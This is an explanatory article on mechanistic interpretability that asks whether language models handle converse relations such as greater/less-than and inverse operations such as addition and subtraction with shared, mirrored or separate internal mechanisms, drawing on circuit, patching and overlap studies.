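# Do language models use the same mechanism for a relation and its inverse?

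## Inverse and converse relations, and three ways a model could handle them

A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, learns many relations between two things, such as which of two numbers is greater, which of two events came first, or who is whose parent. Each of these relations has an inverse, and a person who learns that Ann is Ben's parent can infer that Ben is Ann's child without being told. A language model might handle both facts with one mechanism, two linked mechanisms, or two unrelated ones. Which it uses is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. The answer also matters for safety testing, because an auditor who has examined a behaviour in one direction would want to know whether the result holds in the other.

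### Converse, inverse, symmetric, negated

A binary relation holds between two things in a definite order. If Ann is Ben's parent, "is a parent of" holds from Ann to Ben but not from Ben to Ann. The converse of a relation holds from B to A exactly when the original holds from A to B, so the converse of "is a parent of" is "is a child of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) gives before and after, and above and below, as further examples. A symmetric relation, such as "is married to", is its own converse.

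Strictly, an inverse is a converse in which each item has exactly one partner, so following the relation and then its inverse leads back to the starting item. For example, the successor of 6 is 7, and the predecessor of 7 is 6. Parent and child are not inverses in this sense, because going from Ben to his parent and then to that parent's child may lead to Ben's sister. Many papers ignore the difference. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) uses "inverse" for any converse, with mother and child among its examples, and so does *RotatE* (2019), a method for representing databases of linked facts. The difference matters for testing because the reverse question may have several right answers when the relation is only a converse, so a model can know the relation and still not give the expected answer.

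The converse of a relation swaps the two items, whereas the negation reverses the truth value. The converse of "greater than" is "less than", but the negation, "not greater than", also allows a tie. For 7 and 7, "greater than" and "less than" are both false, while "not greater than" is true. A model that answered "less than" questions by computing "greater than" and reversing the answer would get every tie wrong.

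The cat's being on the mat seems to be the same state of affairs as the mat's being under the cat, although "on" and "under" are different relations. Philosophers dispute how both claims can be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If there is only one state, a single record of it would be enough to answer questions in both directions, but a trained network may still store a separate record for each.

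### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or digits. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers update. This vector is called the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026) describe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* as a shared communication channel running through the model.

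Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads move information from selected earlier tokens to later positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. Since every component only adds to the stream, any later component can use the output of any earlier one.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by filling in the last two digits of the year the war ended. It reports that attention heads pick up the "32", and MLP layers then raise the probability of the numbers above it.

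### Three hypotheses, with a toy model of each

With **a shared mechanism**, the same components handle both directions. Suppose the model maps each number to a size, f(a) and f(b), and computes the difference s = f(a) − f(b). It multiplies s by +1 if the question contains "greater" or by −1 if it contains "less", and answers yes when the result is above zero. For 7 and 4, s is 3, so "Is 7 greater than 4?" gives +3 (yes) and "Is 7 less than 4?" gives −3 (no). A tie gives zero, so the model answers no to both questions. Any damage to f harms both directions equally.

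**A mirrored mechanism** has a separate representation for each direction, and one fixed transformation turns one into the other for every pair. The standard example uses a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. Each person has a vector, the relation has a matrix M, and a candidate fact with subject s and object o gets the score sᵀMo, which is high when the fact is true. Flipping M across its diagonal gives its transpose, Mᵀ, which scores the converse relation because oᵀMᵀs equals sᵀMo. In the simplest version, M has a row and a column for each person, and a 1 in Ann's row and Ben's column means that Ben is a child of Ann. Transposing M puts that 1 in Ben's row and Ann's column, which means that Ann is a parent of Ben. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked for this structure in trained models.

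That simplest grid is a lookup table, though, with one cell for every possible pair. The idea is useful only when the vectors have some structure. For example, if the twelve hours are points on a clock face, the matrix for "next hour" rotates each point by 30 degrees, and its transpose rotates it back. Two examples, 12 to 1 and 1 to 2, are enough to determine the matrix, and its transpose then gives the right previous hour for the ten pairs not used to fit it.

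A model could use **separate mechanisms** for a relation and its inverse. A toy version is a table with one entry reading "child of Ann: Ben" and another reading "parent of Ben: Ann". The entries are independent, so deleting the first leaves the second in place. A model like this, trained only on the first statement, would never form the second entry. This is one possible explanation of the reversal curse, the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

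Real models may well mix these mechanisms. For example, the same attention heads could fetch the two numbers for either question while different MLP layers compare them, so the early stage would be shared and the late stage separate. Shared and mirrored mechanisms also differ little when the transformation is only a change of sign, and the distinction then depends on whether the model holds one signal or two.

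### Why correct answers do not settle it

All three toy models answer every question correctly, provided the table has both entries, so a perfect score in both directions could come from any of them. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models that all reproduced their training facts without error, but only some could work out related facts that the researchers had held back.

Withholding one direction of some facts during training makes a more informative test, because a bare table would have no entry for the missing direction. Success is evidence against separate mechanisms for those facts, but it is consistent with the other two hypotheses. Failure doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. In the shared toy model, a faulty switch would make the model fail at "less than" but not "greater than", even though both use the same signal.

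### Tests that look inside

Researchers usually begin by finding a circuit, a small subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a given task. They then typically check whether the circuit is faithful. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) call a circuit faithful if corrupting everything outside it does not change the model's behavior on the task. Once researchers have a circuit for each direction of the relation, they can count the components the two circuits share.

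Ablation tests whether behaviour depends on a component by removing the component's output, or replacing it with zeros or an average, and observing how the behaviour changes. Activation patching is a more delicate test, in which the experimenter copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. In the shared toy model, s is −6 for the question "Is 3 less than 9?" and the answer is yes. If the experimenter replaces that −6 with the +3 from "Is 7 greater than 4?", the switch stays at −1, so the product is −3 and the answer becomes no. If the two questions used separate signals, the +3 would go into a signal that isn't used to answer "Is 3 less than 9?", and the answer would stay yes.

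The remaining test is to fit a transformation on some pairs and try it on others. Only success on the new pairs is evidence of a rule, because a large matrix can fit pairs that have no pattern in common. In the models of Kim and colleagues, a relation matrix is 896 by 896, and its roughly 800,000 entries are more than enough to fit a few hundred such pairs.

| Test | Shared | Mirrored | Separate |
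|---|---|---|---|
| Count common components | More than for unrelated tasks | Could go either way | About as many as for unrelated tasks |
| Ablate one direction's circuit | Both directions fail | The other fails only if the model derives it from the first | The other suffers no more than an unrelated task would |
| Patch a state from one direction into the other | The answer follows the patched state | Works once the experimenter applies the transformation | No systematic effect |
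| Fit a transformation, try it on new pairs | Works, but with no change or only a change of sign | Works | Fails on the new pairs |

Ablation and patching experiments need to test each relation's circuit on the other relation. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found circuits for ten string-editing operations in one small transformer and then ran each circuit on the other operations. The circuit for writing a string twice also copied strings once with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit had zero accuracy at writing strings twice. Testing only the first combination would have suggested that the two circuits were interchangeable. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes structural overlap, the share of connections that two circuits have in common, from functional overlap, how well one task's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour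 on the other task.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states. It gives weaker evidence than any of these because, as Tigges and colleagues point out, it can pick up features the model does not use. If a probe can read which number is larger during both kinds of question, the information is present both times, but the model might not be using it to produce either answer.

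### How much overlap to expect by chance

Counting common components is the easiest test to run and to misread. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers to do arithmetic and divided them into nodes, where a node is typically one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. In a model for five-digit addition, 48 of the 152 nodes preserved 94% of the original accuracy. A random set of 48 preserved none of it, so the choice of nodes mattered.

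Imagine a second task that also uses 48 of those 152 nodes, picked with no regard to the first. Each node in the first circuit has a 48 in 152 chance of belonging to the second as well, so the expected number in common is

48 × 48 ÷ 152 ≈ 15.2.

Two unrelated circuits would share about 15 nodes by chance, nearly a third of each. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of nodes in both circuits by the number in either, which here gives 15/81, or 0.19. The standard deviation of the shared count is about 2.7, so an overlap of 10 to 20 nodes is consistent with chance, while an overlap of 25 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applies this kind of check to the ten most important attention heads in a model before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The overlap expected by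 chance is far lower there, because two random sets of ten heads from, say, a thousand would usually share none.

Overlap above chance is still weak evidence of a special link between two relations, because circuits for different tasks can also overlap more than chance predicts. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. With the more common of their two extraction methods, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In one model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP layers that probably do general work for any input. An index of 0.56 between the circuits for "greater than" and "less than" would therefore be no evidence of such a link,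 even though it is three times the chance figure in the worked example.

Individual neurons inside the MLP layers are more specific to each task, but they also vary between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between the neurons for unrelated tasks, and ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance on it by 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons. But in a typical case, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits.

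A shared mechanism would not produce an index of 1 either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different variants of the same task, keeping the top 5% of connections in each, and reports average Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66. Random sets of that size would score about 0.03. Two variants of one task can therefore score lower than two unrelated tasks do in the other study, which mainly shows that figures based on different methods and units should not be compared directly.

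Low overlap between two circuits does not prove that they use separate mechanisms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for dissimilar circuits that do the same task, which was to work out who receives the drink when John and Mary go to the store and John gives it away. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every example right. The circuits shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.04. If one task in one direction can yield two circuits this different, then similarly low overlap between the circuits for "greater than" and "less than" could come from the search procedure alone. Tigges and colleagues saw something comparable during training, when the heads doing a task changed but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

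Overlap figures also depend on small decisions about counting. Sheng and Fu (2026) compared the top ten attention heads of two models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to order heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. In one of the model families in *Rewired or Gated?*, the overlap index for connections was 0.67 for the top ten and 0.35 for the top hundred. An overlap figure for a relation and its converse therefore needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks and the overlap between two versions of the same task, both obtained from the same model by the same method.

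## Greater than and less than

"Greater than" and "less than" are a convenient pair of converses to study because any two different numbers have a definite order and an experimenter can generate thousands of examples automatically. Researchers have traced number comparison through several language models since 2023, but nearly all of that work concerns only "greater than". The evidence on "less than" comes mostly from side experiments.

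### GPT-2's circuit for later years

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* studies GPT-2 small, which is now mainly of historical interest. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, so it is small enough to trace component by component. The researchers gave it the unfinished sentence about a war that began in 1732, which stops after the "17" of the end year, and recorded the probability of each two-digit completion. They varied the noun, the century and the start year across 10,000 sentences.

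To score the model, they added up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracted those of the invalid ones:

score = P(year > 32) − P(year ≤ 32).

GPT-2 averaged 81.7%. If all the probability went to two-digit years, that would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones.

They then used path patching to find the components responsible. This is a more precise form of activation patching that changes what one component sends along a chosen route without changing what it sends along others. The replacement signal came from the same sentence with the start year changed to 1701. A component that had made years after 32 more likely would now make years after 01 more likely, including many wrong ones, and the score would fall. They worked backwards from the output and identified seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0).

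The attention heads attend from the last token to the "32" and carry it forward. When the researchers translated the heads' outputs into vocabulary terms, they found a spike at the start year but no comparison yet. MLP 8 mostly prepares the input for the later layers: patching its direct route to the output reduced performance by 14%, whereas patching its routes through the other MLP layers reduced it by 39%. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the probability of the years above 32. MLP 11 does the same for roughly the first fifty years after the start, which in effect limits how long the war can last.

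The neurons in MLP 10 make the comparison together. Each of the 3,072 neurons raises or lowers the scores of a fixed pattern of years, and the start year determines only how strongly it does so. The sum of the ten most important neurons already gives a rough version of "greater than", and adding more neurons sharpens it.

Two further tests checked the circuit as a whole. When the researchers fed the 1701 version of the sentence to everything outside the circuit, the score was still 72.7%, which they reported as 89.5% of the original performance. When they fed it only to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model favoured invalid years. The circuit was therefore sufficient for most of the behaviour, and the model could not do the task without it.

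They could not determine whether the MLP layers use a number's size or a memorised table of which years follow which. The model's internal states were ordered by year, but removing the dimensions that held this order had little effect on performance. The distinction matters for "less than" because a measure of size would work with a change of sign, whereas inverting a table of later years to select every year not in it would wrongly include the start year.

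### The same circuit on the wrong question

The circuit also works on other sentences. By itself, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a sentence about a price range. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising list of years, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

The researchers also reversed the sentence to "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". The answer should now be a year before 32, but GPT-2 still favoured years after it. It made the same mistake with dates BC, where a war that began in 732 BC should end in a year with a lower number. In both cases the circuit alone reproduced over 90% of the model's behaviour. Patching the circuit's components improved the answers, because those components pushed the probability towards higher numbers.

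In terms of the toy model of a shared mechanism, GPT-2 has the signal, but its switch always stays at +1. It uses the same components for both questions but answers only one of them correctly.

Counting shared components would miss this, because the two circuits are nearly the same. If the two directions shared a working mechanism, ablating it should harm both, but here ablation harms one and helps the other. A faithful circuit reproduces whatever the model does, including its errors, so overlap between two circuits can be evidence about how the model handles a converse only if the model answers correctly in both directions.

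GPT-2 failed differently on another prompt, "1732 is smaller than 17". It always repeated the 32, and it relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLP layers. There is no sign that the model compared anything, so this is not evidence of a separate mechanism for "less than". The prompt also calls for a year later than 1732, not an earlier one, so the existing circuit could have supplied the answer.

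These prompts suggest that the circuit responds to a kind of sentence rather than to the relation. It ran on a narrative with two dates, even when the answer had to be earlier, but not on an explicit comparison whose answer had to be later. It also ran on random lists of years that implied no order. After a short list, GPT-2 mostly predicted a number larger than the last one, and smaller numbers became equally likely only when the list had about twenty items. Successor heads, the attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, have a similar bias towards larger numbers. Dates in ordinary text mostly run forwards, so a default towards later years would usually be right, and a test that only required later years would not reveal it.

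### How Qwen2.5-7B finds the larger of two numbers

GPT-2's failures limit what we can learn from it about converses, so it is better to study a model that compares numbers reliably. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. Their prompt gave one worked example and then a sentence to complete, such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

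By layer 13, the model represents the size of each number along a single direction in the residual stream at that number's own position. The further a state lies along this direction, the larger the number. The states for successive numbers also form a curve, but the comparison uses only their values along this direction. When the researchers took the first number's value from one run and put it into another, the answer changed as predicted in 94% of new cases.

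The two readings start out at different tokens, so the model has to bring them together. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's reading to the second number's position and writes it along a new direction, v₁. The second number's own reading is already there along another direction, v₂. The state at that position then contains the sum

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ convert them into readings. Because v₁ and v₂ are nearly at right angles, adding the readings does not blur them. Each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane, and a straight line divides the pairs with a larger first number from those with a larger second number.

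The model draws that line in two steps. First, neurons in layer 14's MLP make local comparisons, each covering only part of the plane. Some respond when the second number is larger and both numbers fall within a certain range, while others respond to the range alone. Neurons in layer 15 then combine these into a comparison that covers the whole plane. Their output is positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is. They write the result along a single direction, where it acts as a binary flag. Hindupur and colleagues found twelve neurons, six in each layer, that carry out much of this computation. Holding those twelve fixed greatly weakened the effect of changing the two readings.

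The flag selects a position, not a value. In one test, the researchers took the first number's reading from a run with 99 and 61 and put it into a run with 12 and 61. The model answered 12. The inserted reading made the model treat the first number as the larger one, and the later layers then output the number that was actually in first place.

Interfering with the comparison can make the model write out the smaller number even when the prompt asks for the maximum. To answer a "minimum" question, the model might therefore only need to use the same comparator neurons and then reverse the flag's sign, which would be a shared mechanism. But Hindupur and colleagues asked only for the maximum, which they list as a limitation. The larger number is the answer to every one of their prompts, so the flag could mean either "the first number is larger" or "the first number is the one to write out". Reversing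 the flag would give the minimum only if it has the first meaning. Otherwise, the model would have to take account of the word "minimum" before layer 15 sets the flag.

Their results make full sharing less likely for three numbers. At each number after the first, the model sets a flag for whether that number is the largest so far, and a later attention head uses the flags to find the maximum. The lists 50, 80, 30 and 50, 80, 60 produce the same flags, because 80 is the largest so far when it appears and the third number is not. But the minimum is 30 in the first list and 50 in the second, so these flags cannot identify it. To find the minimum, the model would need flags for "smallest so far", or it would have to reverse the readings before they reach the comparator neurons. It could still use the same readings for both questions.

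The researchers found some of the directions by distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. This search can find a shortcut that often fails on new cases. One direction fitted to only 16 examples worked on all of them but on just 69% of new cases, so the researchers used 128 examples. Most of the evidence also shows only that changing these states is enough to change the answer. The model may have other ways of reaching the same result, and a "minimum" question might use one of them.

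### Separate paths to "Yes" and "No"

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models from three families, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and looked at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Every model was right at least 98% of the time. To find the components involved, they swapped the two numbers, which flipped the correct answer, and patched states between the two versions.

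Patching two attention heads in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B did the most to restore the original answer. On a scale where 1 is full restoration, head 5 scored 0.37, head 7 scored 0.20 and the next best head scored 0.07. Adding or subtracting the main direction in either head's output smoothly shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No", and often flipped the answer. Both heads depend on an earlier head in layer 20. Head 5 is the main contributor to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 7 is the main contributor to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No".

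This could be one path for "greater than" and another for "less than", but the second path could instead represent "not greater than", since "No" is also the right answer for a tie. The experiment could not separate the two meanings because it excluded ties by using only pairs whose answer changed from "Yes" to "No" when the numbers swapped places.

Swapping the numbers doesn't test the converse either. "Is 4 > 7?" has the same answer as "Is 7 < 4?", but the model must interpret a different symbol to answer the second question, and Bhardia and colleagues used only ">". As with the Qwen flag, two descriptions of the signal always coincide, because the first number is larger exactly when the answer is "Yes". The signal they call "greater than" might therefore be an early form of the answer.

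The other Qwen models were broadly similar. In Qwen3-1.7B, two heads in layer 17 have the same role, and both receive input from one head in layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, a single head had the clearest effect. But in Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, the "Yes" and "No" cases had already separated in the residual stream before the layer with the highest-scoring head. In Llama they had separated by layer 13, and the head is in layer 15. In Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, and the head is in layer 25. The researchers concluded that these two models spread the comparison over many components.

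| Model | Highest-scoring head | Score | Next best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama3-8B | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The scores support that conclusion for Gemma, where no head matters much. They are less convincing for Llama, whose best head outscores its other heads by a wider margin than Qwen2.5-7B's does. Llama is clearly different in that the signal appears before the head acts on it.

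It is also unclear whether the Qwen heads compute the comparison, as Bhardia and colleagues argue, or only pass it on. Their evidence is that principal component analysis did not separate the "Yes" and "No" cases in the input to the heads' layer. That method picks out the directions in which states vary most, so it can miss a small but usable signal. Attention heads also fetch information from earlier tokens, where the comparison could already be complete. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hindupur and colleagues found a finished comparison at the second number's position by layer 15. The head that Bhardia and colleagues identified in Qwen2.5-7B acts three layers later, at the end of the prompt, so it may be moving a result that other components produced. However, the two studies used different prompts, and no one has traced the result from the second number's position to that head.

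Because the models differ, whatever the reason, finding that a Qwen model uses the same mechanism for "greater than" and "less than" would not establish that Llama or Gemma does.

### Asking for the smaller one

A few experiments include questions whose answer depends on which number is smaller. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about the smaller number, such as "Einstein born before Newton?", and about the larger number, such as whether one city's latitude is higher than another's. They found a direction for each quantity in the models' internal states, then shifted the state for the second name along it. In Llama3-8B, shifting along the birth-year or death-year direction flipped far more answers than shifting along a random one, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar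 results for birth years.

The latitude results were much weaker, but that isn't evidence that the model handles "smaller" and "larger" differently. The two questions are about different quantities, and Llama3-8B was right on only 56% of latitude questions even with the best of ten prompts, compared with about 75% for dates. The measure also counts every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the direction the shift should produce. A proper comparison would have used "born before" and "born after" questions about the same people.

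Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a contrast in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models to compare quantities with units, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and included prompts for both the larger and the smaller quantity. For masses, the prompts used "heavier" and "lighter".

They measured how close each comparison was by taking logarithms to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with metres as the base unit, the margin is

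log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04.

The negative sign means that 1.2 m is larger, and the small value means that the two are close. Accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. In Qwen3-4B-Base, this pattern held for both "larger" and "smaller". Accuracy tended to be higher on prompts that asked for the larger quantity, although not in every setting.

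Similar accuracy curves are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because close comparisons are hard for almost any method. The individual errors would be more informative. Suppose that a model wrongly picks 110 cm as the larger length. If it answers the "smaller" question from the same comparison with the sign reversed, it should pick 1.2 m as the smaller one, and so make the matching mistake. Near the boundary, suppose that accuracy is 60% on each question. With a shared comparison and a reliable switch, the two answers would always name different quantities. If the errors were independent, they would do so only when both answers were right or both were wrong, which is

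0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Sasaki and colleagues report accuracy by margin and not these paired answers, but the calculation would need only the model's outputs. A high figure would not be conclusive, since two separate mechanisms could rely on the same misleading cues. A figure near 52% would count strongly against a shared comparison.

Sasaki and colleagues found evidence of such cues for the "larger" question. They tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity to the other. Among the closest comparisons of metric lengths, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation, while two crude facts, which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit, explained 76%. The model has trouble with pairs like 110 cm and 1.2 m because the first has the larger numeral but the second has the larger unit. The researchers then changed the model's internal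 states for the difference in numerals and the difference in units, which steered its answers better than changing its states for the two total lengths.

All of this internal analysis used prompts that asked for the larger quantity, so the study compares the model's behaviour for "larger" and "smaller" but not the mechanisms. The study also swapped the order of the two quantities, and the model chose the same one 93.9% of the time. This shows that order had little effect, but the swap did not change the relation word.

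### The missing experiment

No study appears to have compared the internal mechanisms for "larger" and "smaller" in a model that answers both well. The Qwen2.5-7B results make such an experiment fairly easy to design. An experimenter could check that the model is equally accurate on "minimum" prompts, then patch the flag from a "maximum" run into a "minimum" run.

If the flag comes from "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", it might mean either that the first number is larger or that the first number is the one to write out. Patching the flag into two different "minimum" prompts would show which meaning is correct.

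| Prompt that receives the flag | Answer without the patch | If the flag marks the larger number | If the flag marks the number to write out | If "minimum" does not use the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum of 20 and 70 is | 20 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| The minimum of 70 and 20 is | 20 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

If only the first prompt's answer changes, the two questions share a comparison and the model applies the switch afterwards. If only the second changes, they share the final step of selecting a number, but the comparison before it could be shared or separate. The experimenter would then repeat the test earlier in the model, on the number readings in layer 14. If neither changes, the mechanisms could be separate or mirrored. The experimenter would then fit a transformation between the "maximum" and "minimum" states on some pairs of numbers and test it on others.

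A control is also necessary, such as "The first of 20 and 70 is", which has the same form but requires no comparison. If inserting a flag from "The maximum of 10 and 60 is" changes the control's answer from 20 to 70, then the flag is a general pointer to the answer, and finding it in both "maximum" and "minimum" questions would not be evidence about converses in particular.

The same approach would work for the "Yes" and "No" heads. With ">" alone, the order of the numbers always matches the answer, so adding "<" is necessary to distinguish the two. "Is 7 > 4?" and "Is 4 < 7?" both have the answer "Yes", but the larger number comes first only in "Is 7 > 4?". If patching a state from "Is 7 > 4?" into "Is 4 < 7?" changes the answer to "No", the state carries the order of the numbers, whereas if the answer stays "Yes", the state may carry only the answer. Ties would be a simple behavioural check,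 since a model that answers "less than" by just negating "greater than" gets them wrong.

Training a probe would be easier than patching but would not answer the question, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes identified the larger number from the models' internal states more than 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Mistral 7B was at chance because it nearly always named the second number, while the probe on its internal states was right 96% of the time.

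The position of the relation word also affects how to interpret the results. A transformer of this kind processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. In "The minimum of 20 and 70 is", the relation word comes first, so the model can adapt its comparison to the question from the start. In "Of 20 and 70, the smaller is", the model reaches both numbers before the relation word. Its states at the numbers must be identical for "larger" and "smaller", because the text up to that point is identical. Any comparison found there would therefore be the same for both questions, and researchers would have to examine the later components to learn whether the model uses it for both.

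## Addition and subtraction

Addition and subtraction are inverse operations, not converse relations between two things, since each takes two numbers and produces a third. They are still relevant because fixing one of the numbers turns them into strict inverse relations, such as "3 more than" and "3 less than". Researchers have also traced both operations inside models that perform both well. Nobody appears to have done the same for "greater than" and "less than".

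### Carrying and borrowing

In the 2026 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues analyse 46 small transformers, nearly all with two to four layers. Sixteen only add, seven only subtract, and 23 do both. Each digit is a separate token, and the models write the answer from left to right, so the first digit, which may depend on the last column, can be the hardest.

To add 555 and 448, a person starts on the right, where 5 + 8 is 13, and carries a 1 that turns the 9 in each of the other columns into a 10, giving 1003. A model that starts on the left must compute that carry before it writes anything. Quirke and colleagues used the models' internal states to work out how they do this. The model sorts each column into one of three classes. A column carries if its digits add up to 10 or more, doesn't carry if they add up to 8 or less, and depends on the column to its right if they add up to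 exactly 9. Here the hundreds and tens both depend on the units, which carry, so all three columns carry. The model separately finds the last digit of each column's own sum (9, 9 and 3). Adding the incoming carries gives 0, 0 and 3, and the carry out of the hundreds gives the leading 1.

Subtraction works the same way. In 425 − 127 = 298, the units column borrows because 5 is less than 7. The tens digits are equal, so that column borrows only because the units column does, and the hundreds column does not borrow. The columns' own differences are 3, 0 and 8, where the 8 is 5 − 7 with ten added. Subtracting the borrows, again adding ten where the result is negative, gives 2, 9 and 8.

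For 127 − 425, the hundreds column needs to borrow but has no column to its left, so the answer is negative. The model then needs to subtract the top digits from the bottom digits to get −298. The borrow in the leftmost column is in effect a comparison of the two numbers, since it shows which is larger.

| Sub-task for each column | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Find the column's own digit | Last digit of the sum | Last digit of the difference, top minus bottom or bottom minus top |
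| Certain carry or borrow | Sum is 10 or more | Top digit is smaller |
| Certainly none | Sum is 8 or less | Top digit is larger |
| Depends on the column to the right | Sum is 9 | Digits are equal |

The sub-tasks match so closely because subtraction can be rewritten as addition. For example, 425 − 127 can be computed by replacing each digit of 127 with nine minus that digit, which gives 872, and then adding 425 + 872 + 1 to get 1298. Dropping the leading 1 leaves the answer, 298. Each column of this sum carries exactly when the same column of the subtraction does not borrow. A model could therefore subtract by applying one fixed transformation to the second number and then running its addition circuit. The matching sub-tasks do not show that any model does this, because addition and subtraction could use separate components to carry out these sub-tasks.

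### How much of the addition circuit subtraction reuses

Quirke and colleagues trained nine of the 23 mixed models from scratch. For each of the other 14, they copied the weights of an accurate addition model into part of a new model, then trained the new model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one sample model, 96 nodes affected the answers, of which 48 came from the addition model and 48 were new.

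| Type of question | Inherited nodes used (of 48) | New nodes used (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 | 24 |

At least 34 of the 48 inherited nodes must serve both addition and positive-answer subtraction, because 42 serve one and 40 serve the other. Across the whole model, 61 nodes serve addition, 70 serve positive-answer subtraction, and at least 35 serve both. A six-digit mixed model with three layers and four heads per layer has 330 nodes, and two random sets of 61 and 70 would share about 13. The overlap is therefore well above chance, although some of the shared nodes may do general work that any question needs.

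The researchers also identified what many of the nodes do. Nodes that originally computed a column's sum typically learned to compute both kinds of difference too, and nodes that detected carries learned to detect borrows. Other heads attend to the operation symbol and the sign of the answer, which the model needs in order to choose between the results.

The inherited circuit had to change to do this. When the researchers restored the copied weights every 100 training steps, accuracy fell. A six-digit model in which they restored only the useful heads made 8 subtraction errors per million questions, while another in which they also restored the MLP layers made 3,120. This suggests that subtraction needs changes in the MLP layers more than in the heads, but the comparison rests on one model of each kind, and the less accurate one also had fewer heads per layer.

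Quirke and colleagues report that nodes serve both addition and subtraction even in mixed models trained from scratch, so weights inherited from an addition model cannot be the whole explanation for the sharing. Total node counts would not have revealed this sharing. With six digits, a from-scratch mixed model uses 80 nodes, fewer than the 104 used by separate addition (46) and subtraction (58) models. With eight digits, the mixed model uses 168, more than the 148 used by the two separate models.

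Learning to add may also help a model learn to subtract. Only two of the seven subtraction-only models made fewer than ten errors per million questions. On ten-digit questions, the subtraction-only model made 6,672 errors per million, a mixed model trained from scratch made 295, and one that started from an addition model made 7. But both mixed models had an extra layer, which could account for some of the improvement.

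### Separate signals for carries and borrows

Addition and subtraction share many nodes, but the borrow signal is not just the carry signal with its sign flipped. In a six-digit mixed model, Quirke and colleagues found the directions along which the model reads the final carry or borrow, and compared them using the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. This value is 1 for directions on the same line, including opposite ones, and 0 for directions at right angles. It was about 0.9 (roughly 26 degrees) for the two kinds of subtraction, but only about 0.21 (roughly 78 degrees) between the carry direction for addition and the borrow direction.

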